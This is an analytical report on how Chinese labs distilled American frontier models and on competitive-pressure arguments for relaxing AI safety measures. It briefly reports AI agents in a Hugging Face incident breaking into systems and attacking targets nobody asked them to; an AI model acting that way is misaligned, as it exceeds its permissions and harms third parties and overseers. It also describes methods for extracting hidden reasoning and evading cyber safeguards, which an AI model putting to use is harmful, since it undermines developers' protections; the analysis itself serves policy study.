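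A classifier can limit what a rival copies, even though the rival can't copy the classifier itself. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the cyber safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Z.ai's staff thought were weaker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such blocking could explain Kimi K3's weakness at advanced attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. The explanation is plausible but untested, and Kimi K3 may simply be weaker at long, difficult tasks. Anthropic also found that general reasoning carries over to dangerous subjects, which suggests that blocking those subjects alone would offer only partial protection.

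## How much rival labs have gained from copying

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts of what rival labs have collected from a closed model. In February 2026, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) to three Chinese labs, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

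The September figures were more than ten times as large, totaling about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 151 million to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. These totals aren't a fair way to rank the labs because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate, and Anthropic doesn't say what either did in the rest of the year.

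Much of this traffic was meant to collect reasoning traces, which were the most useful material in the experiments on mathematics. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude wrote out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Claude normally returns only as a coded reference.

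The counts leave out some copying because they cover only Claude, and only traffic that Anthropic could trace. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that customers used to access Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to save the exchanges that passed through the reseller.

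### The accusation and the denial

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusation had no factual or legal basis, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). An August article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory magazine, had defended distillation as a legitimate technique for keeping AI development open, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

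In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Its report, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes distillation spreading from university research into ordinary industrial use. The examples are openly disclosed and mostly small. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

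These documents show that training on American models' outputs is common in China and that many people there see no need to hide it. They can't confirm Anthropic's totals, because a published paper about 5,000 answers isn't evidence of a covert campaign of 151 million exchanges. They also don't establish how much the practice has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

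### How much training text this could be

In Interconnects in February, Lambert converted Anthropic's exchange counts into tokens. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, Olmo 3's SFT data came to 20 billion tokens. Applying the same assumption to both of Anthropic's reports gives the following estimates.

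| Laboratory | Exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *February report* | | | |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 |
| *September report* | | | |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 76–189 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 12–29 |
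| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 6–15 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.2–0.5 |

The September campaigns together come to between 1.9 and 4.7 trillion tokens, or about 95 to 237 times Olmo 3's SFT data.

Lambert's judgment of DeepSeek needs revising in this light. He expected its use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had done it without much of the company knowing. That was reasonable for 150,000 exchanges. Five months later DeepSeek made 80 times as many in two weeks, and by Lambert's own yardstick that is a substantial amount of post-training data. (DeepSeek had previewed V4 in April, so the July exchanges can't have contributed to that version.)

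The token totals probably overestimate the amount of training data. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean text it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude rebuild programming environments and judge answers, and some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were requests forwarded from their customers.

When a model works with tools, each new request usually carries the whole session so far. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 500 tokens, it contains 25,000 tokens of new text, but the 50 exchanges, counted at full length, contain 637,500. Lambert's figure could therefore represent far less new text if it includes this repetition.

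Even if the laboratories kept only one exchange in ten, they would still have plenty of text, between 190 and 475 billion tokens. The scale can be roughly checked against Anthropic's statement, reported in Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, that it has given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic by fighting these campaigns, although that traffic would include text sent to Claude as well as text Claude wrote.

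The totals don't measure how much the student models improved. The Berkeley group's students stopped improving as their chat data grew, while the s1 team got a large gain from a thousand traces. Lambert called quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" and doubted that anyone could easily express the benefit in months, though several people have since tried.

### Measuring how far behind a laboratory is

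Lag usually means how long ago the leaders reached the level that the follower has now. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap, as opposed to the forward-looking one, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level and therefore has to be forecast. If $F(s)$ is the best score any leader had achieved by date $s$, and $C(t)$ is the follower's best score today, then

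$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : F(s) \ge C(t)\}$$

The research organisation Epoch AI places models from different years on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Part of that spread arises because labs release models months apart, so the top score rises in jumps. Suppose the leaders' models score 140 in January, 145 in April and 150 in September, and a follower releases a model in October. If it scores 145, it is six months behind, because the leaders reached that score in April. With a score of 146 it would be only one month behind, because no leader had reached that level before September. The index can't reliably separate scores that close. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 144.6, with a confidence interval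 from 141.0 to 147.2. The average lag over many releases is therefore much more reliable than the lag for one model.

Other recent estimates are similar or slightly lower. The UK AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that V4 was about three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chris McGuire said in a discussion published by the Council that a joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

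Release dates may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, points out that American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Its author personally estimates that this adds about two months to the lead.

### Estimates of the lag without copying

The most developed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk sets out its reasoning. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months.

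80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* restates this as giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two versions agree if the lead grows with the logarithm of the computing ratio $R$:

$$\text{lead in months} = 13 \times \frac{\log R}{\log 16}$$

Each doubling of the ratio then adds 3.25 months to the lead. Quadrupling the follower's chips would cut the ratio from 16 to 4 and the lead from 13 months to 6.5.

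ChinaTalk's own estimate is broader. It estimates that China's lag of 6–7 months would become 13–14 without any of the benefits of following a leader, which it calls drafting, as in cycling. Besides distillation, these benefits include learning which research ideas work, stealing secrets, and waiting a few months to buy practice environments for reinforcement learning (RL) at a tenth of the price.

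The third estimate comes from Saif Khan, a former White House technology official. The Economist article republished by Hindustan Times puts the current lag at three to six months and reports Khan's view that it could almost double without distillation.

| Estimate | Lag now | Lag without it | What "it" covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | about 6.5 months | about 13 months | Distillation | Lead expected from computing, less an allowance for distillation |
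| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months | All fast-following | IFP's estimate plus a judgment about the other routes |
| Khan | 3–6 months | almost double | Distillation | None given in the article |

The three estimates may be little more than variations on one estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk's estimate builds directly on IFP's, and IFP lists Khan as one of its fellows, although The Economist identifies him with a different organisation.

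IFP's allowance for distillation is also the weakest step in its analysis. ChinaTalk says that IFP calibrated this allowance on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Those experiments used much smaller students with full access to the teacher's reasoning, and they show that good reasoning traces can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a student. They don't show how many months a lab gains by adding a rival's text, some of it without reasoning, to the training data of a large model that it already trains by RL.

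A second difficulty is that these estimates leave almost no net effect for other influences on the lag. Thirteen months minus 6.5 is almost exactly the observed lag, so in IFP's account the other influences must either be negligible or cancel out. ChinaTalk's larger category has the same problem. If all fast-following is worth about seven months and distillation alone is worth 6.5, then published research, staff moves, stolen secrets and cheap second-hand data are together worth only about two weeks. ChinaTalk suspects that the total is somewhat higher than 6.5 months, but the estimate for distillation could equally be too high.

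The starting figure of 13 months is uncertain too. A company with 16 times the computing power doesn't necessarily use 16 times as much to build models, because it also has to serve its customers. 80,000 Hours notes that ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has in a month. If the ratio for research and training were 8 to 1, the formula would give a lead of 9.75 months, and distillation and everything else would have to explain only about three months.

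A gain of three to seven months is therefore consistent with this reasoning, though the gain could be smaller if other advantages contributed a lot.

### Talent, design and access to chips

The Economist reports that more than half of the world's leading AI researchers, judged by papers at the NeurIPS conference, are of Chinese origin. Not all of them work in China, but 80,000 Hours reports that more and more are staying there. Chinese labs have also made important efficiency improvements, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Lambert argues that they also have strong reinforcement learning systems of their own.

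These strengths shorten the lag only if they exceed the corresponding American ones. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that labs with little computing power have no obvious reason to find better methods faster than labs with a lot, since labs with more can run more experiments. Chinese improvements also spread to American companies because Chinese labs publish them. These are good arguments against the claim that Chinese labs are unusually efficient, but weaker ones against the simpler point that a capable team can repeat a known result quickly.

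Epoch AI gives examples of teams repeating a leader's results. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Soon after OpenAI released o1, several other laboratories had reasoning models. Knowing that something is possible can be enough for others to put effort into it. A laboratory could gain several months this way without querying the leader's model.

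Estimates of how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation also depend on how many American chips they use. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits, and smuggle others, but they rent most of all. Tencent has a deal with Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. IFP's ratio already counts rented computing, so renting can't be added as a further explanation. But if the count missed any chips, the expected lead would be smaller, leaving less for distillation to explain. According to McGuire, the White House has said that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand, as well as distilled data, to train Kimi K3.

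Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but gave no figure. Kyle Chan, who researches Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain the laboratories' progress. He said in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. The two views are compatible, and neither Anthropic nor Chan estimated how many months of progress the laboratories gained from copying.

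Test results conflict on whether Chinese labs lag least in the skills they have copied most, so this comparison is still weak evidence of how much copying has helped them. ChinaTalk argues that they have copied most in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming task with tools, and that this is also where they are closest to the American labs. MiniMax's and Alibaba's campaigns both targeted agentic coding, and Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard soon after its release. But Chinese models were well behind at long coding work on both CAISI's private programming test and LoLBench's new tasks.

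### ByteDance's ban on outside models

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division to stop distilling any model that wasn't ByteDance's own. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap with the leaders, and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" them that way. AI Under Heaven and The Economist both quote this paraphrase, and The Economist adds that Zhang acknowledged ByteDance was falling behind because it had given up distillation.

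In principle, this is an excellent natural experiment. If ByteDance stopped copying while its Chinese competitors continued, and then fell behind them with its chips and staff unchanged, the gap that opened would be a fair estimate of how much copying had helped. ByteDance had been among the strongest Chinese developers, and in March its Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was the best Chinese model on Arena, scoring 1,464 against 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Next Web (2026). On Arena's scale, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer Claude's reply about 56% of the time.

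The ban can't have caused the deficit, because Zhang announced the ban in the same month that he admitted to falling behind, and a model takes months to train and release.

AI Under Heaven mentions in a note that ByteDance once distilled OpenAI's products but had banned distillation of all closed-weight models (those the developer doesn't let others download) since 2023. If staff obeyed that policy, ByteDance built the leading Chinese model of March 2026 without training on Claude or ChatGPT, which is evidence that a laboratory can get very close to the leaders without copying them directly. The July ban would then have mainly extended the policy to open models, such as those of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

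Such an addition could still matter, because open models may pass on some of the American models' abilities to other developers. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil secures lasting gains for the whole Chinese AI ecosystem. For example, if Alibaba trains Qwen on Claude's reasoning and ByteDance trains on Qwen's, ByteDance benefits from Claude without querying it.

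If staff did not obey the 2023 policy, the July ban was a larger change, and the harm it did should be visible in later models. Even then, the comparison with rivals would be imperfect, because ByteDance has other businesses to fund it through a period of weaker models and may spend more on its own RL to make up for the loss. Its motive is also in doubt, since The Information reported that the ban was meant to avoid angering the White House. Zhang's remark is still useful as an opinion, because he has access to the company's internal results and little reason to exaggerate its weakness, although he was also defending an unpopular decision to his staff.

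### After the new defences

On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That figure doesn't cover other kinds of output. The safeguards keep reasoning data from moving between accounts, screen requests for attempts to extract it, and ban or charge the accounts responsible. Clubic notes that the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the effect will last. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI has reported that testers it asked to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its changes and less than 1% afterwards.

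A cut of that size would still leave a lot of text. If the September campaigns yielded 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens, all of them reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 190 to 475 billion over a similar period. A 99% cut would leave 19 to 47 billion, or 1 to 2.5 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT data.

Copiers can also use the outputs that the defences don't hide. When a developer runs Claude as a coding agent, its commands have to reach the developer's machine to edit files and run tests. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory can train on these actions, check the resulting code by running it, and apply its own RL without the hidden reasoning. It also cites research in which a model learned to fill in believable reasoning from only a problem, the solution and a brief summary. Training on that reconstructed reasoning greatly improved student models. Laboratories also keep whatever they collected before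 October.

If copying saves rival labs many months, their lag should grow as they have less text to copy. Late in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, from between three and six. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The Information reported that DeepSeek was dealing with the loss of visible reasoning.

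But the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, which would slow a lab whether or not it copied anyone. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models do relatively badly. American companies had just released a series of stronger models. Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth place on the index between July and September, before Anthropic announced its results, because newer American models overtook it.

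A simpler reason to doubt that the defences had widened the gap so much by November is that, on a fixed scale, a backward-looking lag can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. A lag of seven months could reach 13 only after six months without progress, and the Chinese laboratories have kept improving their models. A jump of several months within weeks would have to come from a change in the scale or a noisy estimate. Anthropic phased in its defences over several model releases, so nobody can date their start exactly, but most of any effect should appear in models released in 2027.

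By then, the best way to separate the effect of losing the text from the effect of losing chips would be to compare labs that faced the same chip rules but had copied to different degrees. Suppose that over a year Alibaba's lag grew by four months, while the lag of a lab that had copied very little grew by one. The extra three months would be a reasonable first estimate of how much Claude's reasoning had helped Alibaba. ByteDance would be the natural choice for the second lab, if its ban holds and if its earlier policy was followed in practice.

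## The competitive-pressure arguments for relaxing safety measures

People who make competitive-pressure arguments say that a developer or country must relax or delay safety measures because a rival would otherwise catch up or overtake it. They treat a lead of a few months as a reason to hurry, though it can also be an opportunity to be careful.

Competitive-pressure arguments can support different concessions. A developer might relax a safeguard, for example by loosening the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. It might shorten a test and release a model after less checking. Or it might decline to slow capability growth, training the next model on schedule even if safety work has fallen behind. These concessions also save different resources. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly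 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. Dropping the monitoring would free processors, whereas dropping a required waiting period would directly save weeks or months.

### The national argument

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that he has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that every month counts. The reasoning is roughly as follows, with the premise about the rival's capability in italics here and in the lists below.

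1. The country with the most capable AI gains a large economic and military advantage.
2. *China is only a few months behind the United States.*
3. Slowing down for safety would cost months that China would use to catch up.
4. Therefore the United States can't afford any delay.

The premises don't justify ruling out every delay. If China is six months behind and a testing rule delays American developers by one month, the United States is still five months ahead. The argument also needs to show that the lead is close to zero, or that each month of it matters more than the harm a month of testing would prevent. Sacks's point that every month counts means that delay has a downside, but the benefits of testing may still outweigh it.

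The argument also applies only to measures that take time or use scarce computing power. It gives no reason to cut back on protecting a model's weights from theft, since theft would give the rival the lead at once.

### The company clause

Some developers reserve the right to lower their own requirements, or decline to promise a pause, if a competitor is less careful.

1. One developer's safeguards do little to reduce the total risk if others release similar models without them.
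2. *A rival has released, or will soon release, a comparable system without comparable safeguards.*
3. A developer that keeps strict requirements alone loses ground and prevents little harm.
4. Therefore it may lower its requirements, or carry on where it would otherwise have paused.

The best-known competitive-pressure argument is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If another developer releases a system that crosses either threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

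OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weak when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would satisfy it. The condition on overall risk matters much more, and OpenAI itself decides whether it is met.

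Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements", a shorter version of the clause. OpenAI's announcement gave the conditions in the next sentence. Under a less noticed passage of the framework, which may matter as much, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's unguarded model can therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and that passage doesn't require a public announcement.

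This wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the old thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for OpenAI's new practices as unfinished. OpenAI attributed the rewrite to its own models' abilities and behaviour, not to a careless rival.

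In the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

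Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore recommends safety standards for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

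Anthropic does make some promises about "highly capable" models that depend on its competitors. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their protections.

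That leaves out a close competitor with weak protections, which is the situation competitive-pressure arguments are about. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover. But the policy doesn't let it weaken its existing protections, and it plans to maintain or improve those against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

Google DeepMind writes in the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, that some protections would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google used to add that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but the 2026 version of this passage omits that.

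The remaining claim is about effectiveness, and the permission to do less is in Google's rules for accepting risk. When Google decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It may also accept less than the recommended security for a model's weights if the lower level matches what others give similar models. Neither rule includes OpenAI's conditions about announcing the change and staying more protective than the rival. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

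According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Yet companies have since accepted some delay. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it wrote that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. These short delays don't show that a company would accept a long one while a rival kept going.

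### Amodei's bounded argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a group of AI agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

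His plan had three steps, which could overlap. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have to check its safety practices, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

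In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That condition limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

1. Capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them, so slowing down would reduce the risk.
2. Authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.
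3. *China is behind by a limited time and would keep going if the democracies slowed down alone.*
4. Therefore democracies can slow down alone only by as much as their lead.
5. Therefore they should widen the lead, which would give them more time to be careful.

Suppose the leaders work at a fraction $r$ of their usual speed for $T$ months, and the rival's speed stays the same. The lead they use up is

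$$\text{lead lost} = (1 - r)\,T$$

A country that started six months ahead and worked at half speed for a year would end up level with its rival. Amodei's conclusion is more permissive than the national argument because, although both rest on a short lead, he treats the lead as time that a country can use for safety.

The American lead may be too short for the slowdown he wants. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, he also wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both figures are right, slowing down alone would use up the whole lead and probably still not provide enough time. The rest would have to come from a wider lead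 or from China slowing down too, so his plan depends on export controls and negotiations.

InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the United States to widen the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and algorithmic secrets, and stricter measures against distillation. Anthropic had made a similar case in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

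In his November essay, he proposed five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safeguards. The speed limit would bar a new frontier model from helping to build later ones for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. Under the last element, authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

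Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but the national lead need not shrink by that much, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and other American companies haven't stopped. The delay does more harm to Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google, because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company acting alone therefore has much less time to spare than the country does, which helps explain why Amodei wants rules that bind all of them.

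In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He disagrees with Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to pull other companies towards safer practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and thinks the strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

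### The argument from copies

A safeguard can also lose value because dangerous abilities become available elsewhere.

1. A safeguard prevents misuse only if the person it stops can't get the same help from another source.
2. *Models of similar ability, with few or no safeguards, are already public or soon will be.*
3. Therefore guarding the original prevents less harm than it otherwise would.
4. Therefore weaker protection for the original may be acceptable.

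Google comes closest to adopting this argument formally. In its rules on misuse, it reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. That reasoning applies to models that already exist. OpenAI predicts in a cybersecurity action plan that such models will soon exist, writing that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long because techniques spread and competitors adapt. But it uses this to argue for giving trusted defenders wider access to AI tools, not for removing safeguards.

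A safeguard is much more useful when an unguarded public model is still months away than when one is already available. Suppose a safeguard would stop 90 of 100 people who want to use a model for an attack. If 80 of those 90 could switch to an unguarded public model, the safeguard would stop only 10. If the public model is still six months away, the safeguard stops all 90 until then, and defenders can use those months to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

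The argument also applies only to misuse. If a developer's own model tries to escape its test environment, the danger is the same whether or not someone else's model is unguarded. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been just as damaging if a public model with the same abilities had existed. Google's framework reflects this distinction. Under it, Google considers other public models when judging protections against misuse, but not when judging the corresponding protections for models that could automate AI research.

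### Which concessions the arguments support

| Argument | Relaxing a safeguard | Shortening a test | Declining to slow capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National argument | Only if it costs time or scarce computing | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's clause | Yes, on conditions | No | Possibly, at the Critical level |
| Anthropic's clause | No | No | Yes, if a close rival is careless |
| Google's clause | Yes, for misuse and theft | No | No |
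| Amodei's argument | No | No | Only once the lead is used up |
| Argument from copies | Yes, for misuse | To some extent | No |

Under OpenAI's framework, the company is supposed to stop developing a Critical model further until it has worked out good enough safeguards. The framework treats this halt as one of the required protections, so the clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements might also let it continue training the model.

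The argument that unguarded copies make safeguards futile can also support slowing capability growth. If such copies follow every new model within months, no safeguard on the original can contain its abilities for long, so the most important decision is whether and when to build the original. Someone who uses the argument to weaken safeguards while training ever more capable models is applying it selectively.

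### The criticism of the race story

Critics accuse AI companies of using competition with China to avoid regulation. A company facing an expensive rule has a reason to present its own interest as the country's, and legislators can't easily check how close a foreign rival is.

Others question the national argument itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern about AI misuse narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to a concern that China might gain "unspecified advantages" by building artificial general intelligence first. In *The Race to What* (2026), Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would become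 military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These questions seriously challenge the national argument, because the damage from losing a few months of lead depends on the answers.

The charge of avoiding regulation doesn't fit Amodei well, because he cites the danger from China to argue for more regulation. He publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI when no federal law would have replaced their rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with new rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the opposite accusation, according to Freedom Bunker. He objects that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Amodei also has a commercial interest in export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's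 Chinese competitors.

A self-interested company can still be right about security. Its leaders may sincerely fear that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI, and China may really be only months behind. The company's self-interest is a reason to check its claims against evidence it doesn't control, such as government tests of Chinese models, rather than reject them.

The strength of the competition argument also depends on how much time the disputed rule would take. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could slow a laboratory down, so a company can object to it in good faith by citing competition from China. Publishing a risk assessment, or letting evaluators watch work that is happening anyway, should take far less time. A company that cites China against those requirements needs to explain how they would make it lose its lead.

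## Whether those arguments depend on capability transfer

Opponents of a slowdown often claim both that Chinese laboratories owe their progress to copying American models and that they will overtake those models if American companies slow down. *America First*, a newsletter essay by mtslive from the summer of 2026, points out that these claims seem to conflict. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models alone might slow both countries.

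Whether these arguments conflict depends on what copying transfers. If it transfers mostly style, the rival's real ability comes from somewhere else or is smaller than it looks. If it transfers ability but the rival needs a constant supply of new outputs from the leader, the rival slows down when the leader does. If the rival can build on what it copied by itself, it can keep improving even when the leader slows down.

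### A simple model of catching up

Suppose a follower is $L$ months behind, so that it is now where the leader was $L$ months ago. The leader's normal pace is 1, meaning one month of ordinary progress per month, and it slows to $s$. The follower's pace is $v$. The gap then shrinks by $v - s$ each month, and the follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{L}{v - s}$$

months, or never if $v$ is not above $s$. The table uses a lag of 6.5 months, the figure that the Institute for Progress (IFP) worked from.

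| Leader's pace | Follower at full pace ($v$ = 1) | Follower at half pace ($v$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 13 months | Never |
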